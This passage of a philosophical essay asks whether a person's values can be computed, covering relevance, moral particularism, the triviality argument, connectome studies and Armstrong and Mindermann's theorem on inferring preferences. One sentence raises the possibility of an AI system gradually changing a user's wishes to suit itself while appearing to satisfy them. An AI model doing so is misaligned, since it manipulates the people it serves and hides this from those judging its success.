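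The main argument of Jaeger and colleagues concerns relevance. Suppose Marta finds foam on the river. She could attend to the smell of detergent, the number of ducks, the colour of the sky or indefinitely many other things, and she attends to the smell. A program could search for the source of the foam once someone had told it which features to consider. To choose those features itself, it would first need to know which considerations are relevant to that choice, and so on without end. Nobody can list all the relevant features in advance, because they have nothing in common and the list would have no definite limit. Jaeger and colleagues call a setting like the river a *large world*, and a setting in which somebody has already defined every problem a *small world*. They argue that algorithms exist only in small worlds, so organisms, which cope with large worlds, must be doing something that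 is not an algorithm.

But the regress applies to Marta too. If she had to decide what was relevant before deciding anything, she would never start. She avoids it because evolution and experience have already made some things stand out to her, and a program can have a starting point too. Jaeger and colleagues would say that the program's starting point came from outside, while hers comes from the need to keep herself alive. This difference in where the goals came from may be important, but it doesn't show that what happens afterwards isn't computation.

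A robot's program also operates in the large world. A self-driving car runs on an algorithm even though no engineer can list everything that might one day affect its driving. Jaeger and colleagues make a good case that no limited being could write a complete theory of relevance. It doesn't follow that a limited being's own sense of relevance is uncomputable. They also accept that an algorithm could superficially mimic the process, which leaves open how many of Marta's verdicts it would get right.

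### The simulated bedroom

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, describes a thought experiment by his collaborator Sahil. One warm night, Marta kicks off a blanket in bed and opens a window. Without her knowledge, an alien superintelligence scans her and her surroundings down to the molecules and runs a perfect simulation of them on a computer. Like our computers, this one stops working if it overheats, and the simulated Marta would then cease to exist.

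She wants to go on living, just as Marta does, so she keeps adjusting her simulated blanket and her simulated window. She does nothing about the computer's temperature, because when she thinks about temperature, she means the simulated kind. Computation is so useful because the same program can run on different materials. Sahil concludes that this same feature cuts a mind off from the materials that keep it running. He expects this to make it hard for AI systems to look after themselves or to care about the world outside their simulation.

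Demski replies that one could tell her. She would then have two ideas of temperature, and would want one temperature for the room she seems to be in and another for the room that houses the computer. Sahil accepts that this is possible but thinks it is much harder than Demski does. He compares it to acquiring a new sense, and says that a sensor can supply information about a thing without making anyone care about it. Demski answers that reinforcement learning has a channel for making an agent care, the reward.

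Commenters on the thought experiment raised a different objection. If the simulation is accurate to the atom, simulated heat affects the simulated Marta exactly as heat affects the original. It makes her sweat, and too much of it would kill her within the simulation, so she has a real drive to regulate it, whatever is happening to the computer. One commenter thought the dispute was about whether the simulation is detailed enough for temperature to play its usual role.

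The commenters are right that she has the same drive. Sahil is also right that the drive is not directed at what keeps her in existence, but this is common. Everyone's life depended on the ozone layer long before anyone knew or cared about it. Once chemists explained what was happening to it, governments agreed to protect it. People didn't need a new sense for this, because they already cared about skin cancer and crops. This example supports Demski, at least for a mind that starts with a full set of human concerns. It is less reassuring about a system that starts with none, which is the case that worries Sahil.

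### What a good judge knows

The other argument against capturing values comes from moral philosophy, and its best-known statement is John McDowell's 1979 paper *Virtue and Reason*. McDowell thinks of kindness as a form of perception. A kind person reliably sees what a situation requires of her, and she doesn't derive this from a principle she could write down. However carefully someone drew up a code of conduct, they would encounter cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong to them.

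For example, Marta might adopt a rule to tell dying patients the truth. She then meets a patient who has made clear he doesn't want to know, and adds an exception. The next patient says the same, but has a daughter abroad who would need a week to reach him. Marta can keep adding clauses, but each time she relies on her judgment to see that the rule needs one.

McDowell rejects as a prejudice the common belief that a person's consistent moral judgments must follow some rule, even if she can't state it. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add two writes 996, 998, 1000, and then 1004, 1008. When the teacher protests, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. No statement of the rule can stop him, since he can misunderstand that too. We agree about how to go on because we share certain reactions and a sense of what counts as similar, not because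 the rule itself fixes every step in advance. So even in arithmetic, McDowell argues, consistency does not depend on such a rule, and we shouldn't demand one in ethics.

This argument may succeed against the prejudice, but it can't show that moral judgment is uncomputable. On this account, whatever is true of Marta's judgments is also true of adding two, which is clearly computable.

### Reasons that change sides

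Jonathan Dancy goes further than McDowell and argues that moral thought doesn't depend on principles at all, a view called *moral particularism*. His argument is that the same fact can be a reason for something in one situation and against it in another. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons can reverse in the same way. Making people laugh usually counts in a joke's favour, but if they are laughing at someone's humiliation, their laughter makes the joke worse.

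If Dancy is right, no list of considerations with fixed weights could be a correct moral theory. But a program isn't limited to fixed weights. Let L be 1 if people laugh and 0 if they don't, and let H be 1 if the joke humiliates someone and 0 otherwise. Then

contribution of the laughter = L × (1 − 2H)

is +1 when the joke is harmless and −1 when it is cruel. Dancy could reply that the formula has exceptions of its own, such as a tyrant who deserves some humiliation, and that its exceptions have exceptions. Perhaps they never end. Still, the example shows that reasons can change sides in a way that is perfectly computable, so a particularist needs the endlessness as well as the reversals.

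### Options on a par

Ruth Chang describes a different difficulty, which arises even for someone who knows all the relevant considerations. Suppose Marta could run a small river museum or move to the city where her sons live, and neither seems better to her. A slightly higher salary at the museum would settle the matter if the two were equally good, but it doesn't. So neither option is better, and they aren't equal either.

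Chang argues that the options can still be compared. Moving to the city is plainly better than running a dreadful museum, and we could improve the dreadful museum by tiny steps until it became the real one. She doubts that one tiny step could turn two comparable options into incomparable ones. She concludes that options can be related in a fourth way, besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being *on a par*.

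Parity doesn't make values uncomputable, because a program can give "on a par" as an answer. It is a bigger problem for recovering a person's values. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one and so give herself a new reason to choose it. If so, nobody can discover from Marta's present values which option she values more, because she doesn't yet value either one more. A scan of her brain might predict which she will choose, but the prediction wouldn't reveal a ranking she already had.

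### A program without moral rules

The most important reply to McDowell and Dancy is that many programs contain no rules of the kind they have in mind. A trained neural network is a program, but it consists of a large set of numbers and some instructions for multiplying and adding them. Nobody writes moral principles into it, and nobody could read any off it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) starts from almost the same premise as the particularists, that people can't adequately describe their values with any set of rules, and concludes that machines should learn human values statistically. A skill can be computable even if nobody can codify it. Phones can recognise faces, for example, though nobody can state rules for recognising a friend's face.

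If Chalmers is right that a program could simulate Marta's brain, a program could also reach the same verdicts she does, whether or not any principle unites them.

One good answer from particularists is that McDowell was writing about correct verdicts, and a program that matched Marta perfectly would also reproduce her mistakes.

Particularists can also argue that a network learns from past cases by finding similarities in their descriptions, while the cases in which kindness requires the same thing may share nothing that someone could recognise without already understanding kindness. On this view, the network would do well on familiar cases and go wrong on new ones without warning. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected in 2000 that if nothing united the right acts except their being right, people couldn't learn the word "right" from examples either. This seems correct as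 far as it goes, since children do learn from a limited number of cases. A particularist can answer that children start with human reactions, which a network has to learn from data.

Lastly, a particularist can accept that the network gives the right answers but deny that it understands why they are right. Marta's values could then still be computable, but it would be doubtful that the network has reproduced them.

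### How well trained models match people

We can test whether networks go wrong on new cases. In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a model trained on about 1.7 million human judgments of everyday situations. People agreed with about 92% of its answers on a test set. Its answers followed some of the reversals that interest Dancy: killing a bear was wrong, killing one to save your child was acceptable, and killing one to please your child was wrong again. But when asked whether to commit genocide if it made everybody happy, it answered yes. It had apparently learned that making people happy counts in favour of an act, but not when it stops doing so.

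General language models soon did well without special training. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with average human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. In 2025 Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly better than that of the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist.

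The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because when scenarios range from murder to small acts of kindness, a model can score highly just by getting the obvious differences right. The scenarios also came from published studies that the model may have seen in training. In 2025, Sarah Schröder and colleagues tested this by changing a few words in such scenarios to alter their meaning greatly, such as turning traps for stray cats into traps for rats. People's ratings changed much more than the models' did. A particularist would predict this kind of failure, because the models relied on how similar the sentences were and missed the detail that mattered.

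In 2025, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found that the language models they tested favoured doing nothing in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most also leaned towards answering "no", so they could give opposite advice depending on how someone worded the question. Mohammad Atari and colleagues found in 2023 that the more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less the answers of OpenAI's GPT models resembled those of people there.

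These studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes. The results so far are evidence that moral judgment has patterns a machine can learn, since a model could hardly do this well without them. They are much weaker evidence that a program can match a good judge in a hard case, because nearly all the studies compare models with the average of many people rather than with an individual like Marta or someone wiser than she is.

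### The reasons behind preferences

A program could predict every choice Marta has made so far and still miss what she values. Suppose she and her neighbour both prefer a clean river to a new car. Marta wants children to be able to swim in it, and the neighbour wants the value of his house to go up. Their preferences match until a developer offers to clean the river and fence it off for the people who live beside it.

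Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that much AI research overlooks this by treating preferences as basic. A preference only ranks one option above another. Philosophers call such a concept *thin*, whereas *thick* concepts, such as honesty or beauty, also describe the thing they evaluate. People construct their preferences from reasons that involve thick concepts, so a system that learns only the preferences is unlikely to extend them to new situations in ways the person would endorse. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people also form preferences by interacting with AI systems. If success means satisfying whatever preferences people express, a system that gradually changes Marta's wishes to suit itself may look as successful as one that respects them.

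Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. If the town has to choose between restoring a wetland and opening a beach, Marta first evaluates each option separately for wildlife, for children and for fairness to the farmers upstream. She then weighs these evaluations against one another as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she decides. People often skip these stages and act from habit, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think we can still understand a habit in terms of the person's values.

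A program could carry out each stage. Judging whether an act is helpful, for example, involves estimating what the other person is trying to do and whether the act brought them closer to doing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect decisions alone to reveal too little about such concepts, and suggest drawing on what language models have learned about how people use words like "helpful". They reject preferences as an account of human values, but would replace them with a richer computational model.

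## Whether there is a fact about which computation a brain performs

Ku's program begins by finding the decision algorithm that a person's brain implements, and Byrnes makes a claim about which algorithm that is. Both assume that a brain performs some computations and not others. According to the *triviality argument*, this assumption is empty, because one can describe any physical object as carrying out any computation. A stone on the riverbed would then perform whatever computation is supposed to determine Marta's values, so either the stone also wants a clean river or computation doesn't determine what anyone values.

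Chalmers, who locates a computation in an object's causes and effects, has to show that these rule out the stone.

### Putnam's clock

Searle claimed in 1990 that the wall behind him could count as running WordStar, a word processor of the time. In his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam had offered a proof of a similar claim, that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton. He began with automata that take no input.

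His proof assumes that an object is never in the same total physical state twice, because light and gravity from its changing surroundings keep altering it. Suppose the object is a clock, and we want it to implement an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. We watch the clock for seven minutes from noon and call its physical states during those minutes s1 to s7.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
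|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical state | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Label | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

We then define A as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6", so the clock goes from A to B and back just as the automaton does. To match a different automaton, we would keep the clock and change the definitions, and we could also use a stone instead of a clock.

Many people feel that "s1, s3, s5 or s7" isn't a real state of anything. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, doesn't rely on this complaint, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude such states, and whether something has a mind ought to be an objective matter.

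### What the clock would have done

Chalmers objects that Putnam's labels cover only the states a system actually went through. He argues that a system implements a computation only if it would also have gone through the right states in other circumstances.

If a lorry had shaken the stone at 12:03, the stone might have entered a physical state that has no label, so its step from A to B was luck. Putnam argues that each state of the object determines the next, but his argument also uses information about outside influences during the next minute. Chalmers replies that the state alone must determine the next one.

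The automaton's table may also contain states that never came up, such as a C that leads to D. Putnam's labels don't assign a physical state to C, so we can't use them to determine whether it would lead to D. Similarly, a wind-up toy that happened to go through states A, B, C and A would not be a ticket machine, because the ticket machine would have returned two coins if someone had pressed "cancel" in state C.

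Chalmers then found that a small repair meets both objections. The object needs a part that runs through a series of states whatever happens around it, which he calls a clock, and a part that stays in whichever of its many positions someone puts it, which he calls a dial. The clock makes the steps reliable, and the dial supplies the states that the actual run never reaches. If the dial is at position 1 during the actual run, we can label the moments at position 2 as C, D and so on. The object would then have gone from C to D if the dial had been at position 2. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input. Most objects probably have both, since marks on a rock could serve as a dial.

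So Putnam was nearly right about automata without input. Chalmers concludes that they are unsuitable for describing a mind, because each can only follow one fixed sequence, like a videotape of someone's life. Marta, by contrast, would have done something else if her phone had rung. Even a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed has inputs in this sense, because a signal in the optic nerve would have changed what happened next.

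Even if we add inputs, a device can count as performing a computation that it doesn't seem to perform. Suppose one device prints 0 whatever number is typed in, and another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If we give the first device a dial and a record of everything typed so far, each possible history leaves it in a different physical state. We can then label each history with the state that the prime-tester would have reached from the same inputs. Chalmers accepts that the first device then implements the prime-tester, and calls the result counterintuitive. It would also mean that two people who behave alike in all circumstances have the same mind, provided each carries a dial and a video camera to record their inputs.

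His remedy is to require parts. The computation becomes a list of entries, as in his account of the brain, and each entry has to match a separate region of the object. For a machine with 1,000 parts that can each take ten values, Chalmers counts 10^1000 possible overall states. Each of them must lead to the right one of 10^1000 successors, so the chance that an arbitrary set of states satisfies every rule is less than

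1 in (10^1000)^(10^1000)

With only two parts of two values each, the system would have four overall states, each with four possible successors, so the chance would be 1 in 4⁴, or 1 in 256.

These figures give the odds for one arbitrary way of matching the object to the machine, but someone defending Searle's wall may search through every possible way. The rule about separate regions therefore matters a lot, because it limits the search. Chalmers admits that nobody can prove the wall fails while we don't know what matter is ultimately made of, since every proton might have an infinitely rich structure. But he thinks anyone who believes this needs a remarkably strong argument. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, argues that finite machines of this kind still have trivial implementations if they take no input. So a computationalist seems to need machines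 with inputs as well as parts.

Tim Maudlin raised a different worry in 1989. Suppose someone blocks a connection in Marta's brain that she isn't currently using. Her brain would now respond differently in some situations, although its current activity is the same. It would be strange if blocking the connection changed what she feels.

Maudlin's point is troubling for a theory of experience but much less so for a theory of values. Part of what it means for Marta to value the river is that she would act if someone proposed to dam it, even if nobody ever does. A block that removed this readiness would remove some of her concern for the river, though she might notice no difference today.

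### Grouping first or stepping first

Requiring the right behaviour in all circumstances amounts to a test on how we group physical states, the same one that Ku's program applies to brains. Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, writes it as

Π(F(x)) = G(Π(x))

Here F is one step of the physics, Π maps a physical state x to its group, and G is the rule for moving between groups. Applying F to x and then Π must give the same result as applying Π to x and then G.

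A counter runs from 0 to 7 and then starts again. We could group its states by whether the number is odd or even, or by whether it is below 4.

| Counter | Next | Odd or even? | Below 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | even → odd | yes → yes |
| 3 | 4 | odd → even | yes → **no** |
| 6 | 7 | even → odd | no → no |
| 7 | 0 | odd → even | no → **yes** |

Grouping the numbers into odd and even passes, because odd and even numbers always alternate. Grouping them by whether they are below 4 fails, because 2 and 3 are both below 4, but only 2 is followed by another number below 4. Someone who knows only that the counter is below 4 can't tell which group comes next, so no rule G exists for these groups.

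The test rejects many groupings, but it can't reject Putnam's clock. If a clock never repeats a state, we can label its state after n steps with whatever state an automaton reaches after n steps, so the next label will always be right.

Dehghani adds that the groups must be physically distinct and that noise must not disturb the steps between them. He also distinguishes memory from computation, using the example of droplets bouncing on a vibrating bath of liquid. Each bounce leaves a wave that later steers the droplet, so the bath stores a trace of its path. Experimenters shifted the timing of the bounces, which made a droplet go back along its path and erase the trace. Dehghani doesn't count this system as an autonomous computer, because the experimenters imposed the shift rather than a state inside the system selecting it. He thinks researchers studying waves of activity in the cortex should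 likewise ask whether a state inside the system selects such changes.

### Work hidden in the labels

The clock that "implements" a prime-tester looks impressive only because we do the computing. To find the label for minute 1,000, we have to run the prime-tester for 1,000 steps ourselves.

*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) builds a general framework that can express this complaint. An *encoding* assigns each state of the computation a set of physical states, and these sets don't overlap. The object emulates the computation if physics always carries it from the set for one state into the set for the next. A *decoding* instead maps the object's physical states to states of the computation.

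Wolpert and Korbel ask for the whole set of computations that an object emulates, because they don't expect to find a single correct one. A laptop that can run any program also emulates chess, for example, if we consider only the states in which a chess program is loaded. Many natural systems likewise emulate infinitely many computations.

They point out that people usually assume, without saying so, that the encoding and decoding involve no serious computation. One way to enforce this is to require that both take *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Reading odd-or-even from a binary counter easily meets this requirement, since one only has to look at the last digit. A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, similarly argues that by Putnam's logic, the list 1, 2, 3 and so on "implements"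 any Turing machine, because step N corresponds to the number N, but that such a mapping only lists the machine's steps.

This restriction explains well why nobody can write a letter on Searle's wall, but it answers the question about minds less completely. Polynomial time describes how the number of steps grows as inputs get longer. Since Marta's brain has a fixed size, we would need a limit on the number of steps itself, and any particular limit looks arbitrary. Wolpert and Korbel also justify the restriction partly on practical grounds, since people want to set up a computer and read its answers quickly, but whether Marta cares about the river shouldn't depend on what is practical for someone else. The restriction at least doesn't depend on what observers know, because it requires only that an easy decoding exist.

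*Computational Implementation* (2016) treats physical realisation as a basic concept, like cause or person, that we can explain but not define in terms of other concepts. That may be right, but it provides no test that a program like Ku's could use to determine which computation a brain performs.

### Parts that keep their jobs

Derek Shiller's *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment* (2026) proposes a property that might help, called *enbrainment*. A system is enbrained to the degree that particular pieces of hardware carry out the major parts of its algorithm. Each piece must do the same job from moment to moment, must not do many very different jobs, and must work for that system alone.

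A chip that only does Bitcoin-mining calculations is highly enbrained, because each circuit performs one stage of the procedure. An online service that generates random numbers for thousands of unrelated programs is not part of any enbrained system, because although its hardware always does the same job, it does that job for all of them.

Fairly distinct parts of the brain carry out different functions. One region of Marta's visual cortex responds to edges, another specialises in faces, and damage to either tends to cause lasting and specific problems. The evidence is less clear for other parts of the brain, and some neuroscientists doubt that functions belong to particular regions at all. Shiller replies that a function could have its own circuit even if that circuit is spread over several regions.

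Enbrainment requires each part of an algorithm to match a piece of the wall that does one job over time, so we can't invent the parts by grouping the wall's molecules however we like. But ordinary computers aren't enbrained either. The same processor runs the spreadsheet and the music player, and data move around in memory while a program runs. Different processors may even produce different parts of one reply from a language model.

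A laptop runs its spreadsheet without enbrainment, so enbrainment can't be necessary for computation in general. One could require it only for minds, and Shiller suggests that some versions of functionalism might. A perfect simulation of Marta's brain in an ordinary data centre would then fail to reproduce her values, while the same simulation on hardware with a dedicated circuit for each neuron might succeed. Without some further reason to care about dedicated parts, this consequence counts against requiring enbrainment for minds. Shiller doesn't claim that enbrainment is the only answer to the triviality argument.

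### Several computations at once

Even if the wall runs nothing interesting, a brain may still run too much. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, observes that very simple devices implement quite different automata at the same time, even on strict definitions. For example, suppose a gate works like this:

| Inputs | Output |
|---|---|
| both above 5 volts | above 5 volts |
| both below 2.5 volts | below 2.5 volts |
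| anything else | between 2.5 and 5 volts |

If we count only voltages above 5 as "1", the output is 1 when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes "and". If we count everything above 2.5 as "1", the output is 1 when at least one input is, so it computes "or". The meaning of "1" is the same in both cases, and only the grouping of voltages differs. Both descriptions hold for every possible input, so Chalmers's reply to Putnam doesn't rule out either.

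Searle concluded that computation "is not discovered in the physics". Shagrir agrees that calling something a computer is partly a matter of perspective, but he doesn't think this makes everything about it relative to an observer, since what a brain represents may not depend on one. Elsewhere he argues that these cases undermine the sufficiency thesis, because if the thesis were true, one object might have two minds.

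Chalmers doesn't see this as a problem, because he never thought that an object performs just one computation. His desktop computer ran a text editor and a clock program at once, and it was an objective fact that it ran both. This answer is satisfactory for desktops, but for a mind we would still want to know which of the computations determines what the person believes and wants.

The rest of the system can often determine which computation a part performs. If the gate's output goes to a motor that starts only above 5 volts, the difference between 2 and 4 volts has no effect on the motor, so the gate's effect on the motor is that of an "and" gate. Similarly, a grouping of Marta's neural states describes her better if the differences it marks affect her later thoughts and her muscles. Nobody has to choose this grouping, because the connections already exist. This test may not single out one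 description, because different parts of her brain could respond to different thresholds. But it does seem enough to reject the claim that the stone wants a clean river, since that supposed desire makes no difference to anything the stone does.

There is therefore good reason to think that some claims about what a brain computes are true and others false, although no definition of implementation handles every case. How detailed the description of the computation has to be is still an open question.

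### Five levels of description

In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) argue that this question of grain explains much of the disagreement about whether AI systems are conscious. The group, which includes Seth and several Google DeepMind researchers, extends Marr's three levels to five, each describing the same system in finer detail than the one before.

| Level | What a copy of Marta matched at this level would share with her |
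|---|---|
| Behavioural | what she would do in any situation |
| Computational | how her brain processes information to get there |
| Intrinsic causal structure | how the physical parts of her brain act on one another |
| Organismic | how her living body regulates itself |
| Organism-environment | how her body and its surroundings affect each other |

In principle, two systems that match at one level also match at the coarser levels above it in the table, but the reverse isn't true. For example, a giant lookup table could match Marta's behaviour without matching her at any other level. Chandaria and colleagues treat views like Block's, which hold that flesh itself may matter, as limits on what can realise the levels, rather than giving the materials a level of their own.

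They then calculate how likely a system is to be conscious. For each level, one estimates how likely it is that the system has the right features, and then takes an average, weighted by how strongly one believes that this is the level that matters. With the five levels reduced to "coarse" and "fine", the formula is

overall = w × coarse + (1 − w) × fine

Suppose an optimist gives a language model 0.9 on the coarse levels and 0.05 on the fine ones (the numbers here are invented). If she is 90% confident that a coarse level is what matters, the result is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.82. If she is only 10% confident of that, the result falls to about 0.14, although she hasn't changed her mind about the model. A sceptic who gives the same model 0.01 and 0.001 gets at most 0.01, whatever the weights.

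For these reasons, Chandaria and colleagues' figures for current language models range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. They warn that this range shows only how much the figures depend on the assumptions, and is not a measurement. A human scores 1.00 and a thermostat 0.00 under any weighting. A fly scores highly because most of the evidence about it concerns the fine levels. Evidence from behaviour is weaker for language models than for animals, because developers train the models to produce what people say, and the models would do so whether or not they felt anything.

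These levels are about consciousness, and the right level for values may be different. Matching Marta's behaviour is enough to make her values computable, but it may not be enough for a machine to hold them. Chalmers thinks the relevant level for thought is the coarsest one that still explains what causes behaviour, which he says is "probably the neural level or higher".

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

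Experiments on small animals can test whether the neural level is fine enough. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. If the map were enough, it should predict which neurons respond when one of them fires.

In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues checked this by activating neurons one at a time with light and recording the responses of others. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head, and many responses differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because some neurons affect others without a direct connection, by releasing neuropeptides, small proteins that drift to their targets. A map built from the measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring diagram did.

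A simulation of the fruit fly's brain gave a more encouraging result. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built it from a map of more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. They specified which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, but otherwise gave every neuron the same simple rule for when to fire. By activating the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, they correctly identified neurons that real flies need to start feeding.

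The two results conflict less than they seem to. Shiu and colleagues asked which neurons carry a signal from the tongue to the muscles of the mouthparts, and one can learn a lot about a short pathway like this from its wiring, whereas Randi and colleagues tried to predict the responses of neurons throughout the head.

Other researchers have studied what information, besides the wiring, is needed to predict a circuit's activity. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network from the connections of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system and adjusted the cells' unknown properties until the network could detect motion. The simulated cells' activity then matched measurements from 26 earlier studies, so knowing what a circuit is for can make up for some missing detail. In 2025 Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied pairs of artificial networks with identical wiring but different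 cell properties. The wiring alone often did little to constrain the activity, but adding recordings from a small fraction of the neurons was enough to predict the activity of the rest.

Together, these studies suggest that a wiring diagram alone is too coarse to predict activity in general, but they don't show that predicting it requires modeling every molecule. A description that adds the strength of each connection, the properties of each cell type and the main chemical signals might be enough, and it would still describe a computation.

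### What would settle the grain of values

Values may depend on things that a wiring diagram omits. A hungry fly will eat a weaker sugar solution than a fed fly will, and in 2012 Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues found that hunger makes the fly's sugar-sensing neurons more responsive by increasing dopamine signalling to them. The same wiring diagram describes both flies. Flies also learn which smells to approach largely by changing the strength of existing connections, so the diagram may not show what a fly has learned to like. In people, the hypothalamus, where Byrnes locates much of the reward function, relies heavily on neuropeptides.

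We can apply the test of grouping and stepping to Marta's values. Suppose we describe her only by her beliefs, her learned evaluations and a few numbers for states such as hunger and tiredness. If this description is enough to predict how her choices and evaluations will change, even when she faces a new trade-off, then her values have a coarse grain and the chemistry is one way of implementing them. But if the same description fits her on two occasions and she comes to value different things because her neurons carry different receptors, the description fails the test, as "below 4" does for the counter.

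A single failure wouldn't prove much, because researchers can add what was missing. A model of the fly's feeding, for example, may only need one more number, for hunger. The evidence would favour a fine grain if researchers had to keep adding details and each one affected lasting preferences and not just momentary wants, because momentary wants could easily have a finer grain than lasting preferences.

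Researchers can also look for the same value in brains with different chemistry. Prairie voles form lasting bonds with their mates, and decades of drug experiments suggested that they need the receptor for the hormone oxytocin to bond. In 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues bred voles without a working receptor, and the voles still bonded with their mates. Their brains may have compensated as they developed, so the receptor could still matter in ordinary voles. But the bonding survived the loss of a receptor that had seemed essential, which is some evidence for a coarser grain, at least for pair bonding in prairie voles.

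## Whether behaviour and brain data settle what a person values

Even if the computation in Marta's brain fixes what she values, other people might be unable to find out what that is. A 1982 example by the philosopher Saul Kripke shows how much a record of someone's behaviour leaves open, even in arithmetic.

Kripke imagines a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. When someone asks her for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*:

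x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both rules, so her record doesn't show whether 125 or 5 agrees with what she meant before. The triviality argument is similar because it also relies on unintended descriptions that fit everything an object has done.

The natural reply is that she would have said 125 if asked earlier. Kripke objects that what people would say includes their mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry, she would say 115. We want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong, but if we go only by what she would say, she is correctly computing some other function. We can call 115 a mistake only if we already know which function she meant. The same problem arises for values, because people often fail to do what they value.

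### The planner and the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this problem into a theorem. They treat a person's behaviour as the product of two things. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how well it serves what the person wants. (This is broader than the brain signal that Byrnes calls by the same name.) The *planner* p turns those wants into actions, and it includes all the person's good sense, biases and habits. Together they produce a policy π, a complete list of what the person does in every situation:

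p(R) = π

An observer sees only a person's behaviour (π). If a woman in a café always takes cake over salad, at least four pairs of planner and reward fit her choices.

| What she wants | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 1 | 0 | takes the dish with the higher reward |
| Salad | 0 | 1 | perversely takes the dish with the lower reward |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | takes cake from habit |
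| Health | 0 | 1 | takes the higher reward, unless something sweet is in front of her |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy. The proof is trivial, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the policy. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation doesn't help.

This matters for a machine that is supposed to serve her. If it has to order for her and can't determine whether she wants cake or salad, its safest choice is to toss a coin, which on average loses half as much as ordering the wrong dish. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a similar general result that, whatever a machine does, it falls short on some reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

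### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right pair

When several theories fit the data, scientists routinely prefer the simplest, and quus does look more complicated than plus. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward, and argue that preferring the simplest theory fails here.

1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
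2. Some absurd pairs are barely longer than the policy. For example, the woman might want nothing and simply follow π. Or she might want, at every moment, exactly what she does, so that she never makes a mistake. Or she might want to avoid everything she does and always choose the worst.
3. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if the policy takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, each absurd pair might take 1,000,100. The pair we are looking for must also encode which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are, which might take another 50,000 bits.

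Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few bits to the description. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a good account of her values from its exact opposite. All this assumes a programming language that can express operations like "take the largest" briefly. Someone could design a language to make the right pair the shortest, but they would have to know the right pair first.

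Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the right pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affects how much the person will pay for things, and that the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of someone's biases would have to include such details. The conjecture could be false. If the brain contains a separate reward system and planner, the shortest description of the policy may already use that division, and specifying the right pair would then add little complexity. But the right pair would still be no simpler than the absurd ones, so simplicity wouldn't select it.

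### Assumptions that would help

To choose a pair, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which say what counts as roughly rational or which rewards are likely. The usual one is that people are *noisily rational*, so they choose better options more often. In its standard form,

probability of cake = e^(value of cake) / (e^(value of cake) + e^(value of salad))

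Suppose the odds of a woman choosing one option over another equal the exponential of the difference in their value to her. If she takes cake over salad nine times out of ten, she values cake more by ln 9, or about 2.2. This assumption gives a definite answer because it rules out people who tend to choose what they value less. But under it, a weak-willed woman is treated as someone who loves cake, and each time she gives in counts as further evidence that she does.

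One could also assume that choices made calmly and in advance are better evidence of what someone values. A woman who orders salad for next week and asks a friend to hide the cake probably wants to be healthy. But someone could reply that she is only trying to look virtuous, and that her choices at the counter show what she really likes. People constantly make such judgments about one another and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

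They compare this to David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how things ought to be. The comparison fits the difference between a weakness and a taste, since people disagree about what it is reasonable to want. It fits the perverse chooser less well. If functionalism is right, a desire for salad is partly defined by its tendency to make someone choose salad, so a state that always made her avoid it wouldn't be a desire for salad. This follows from the meaning of "desire" without any moral premise.

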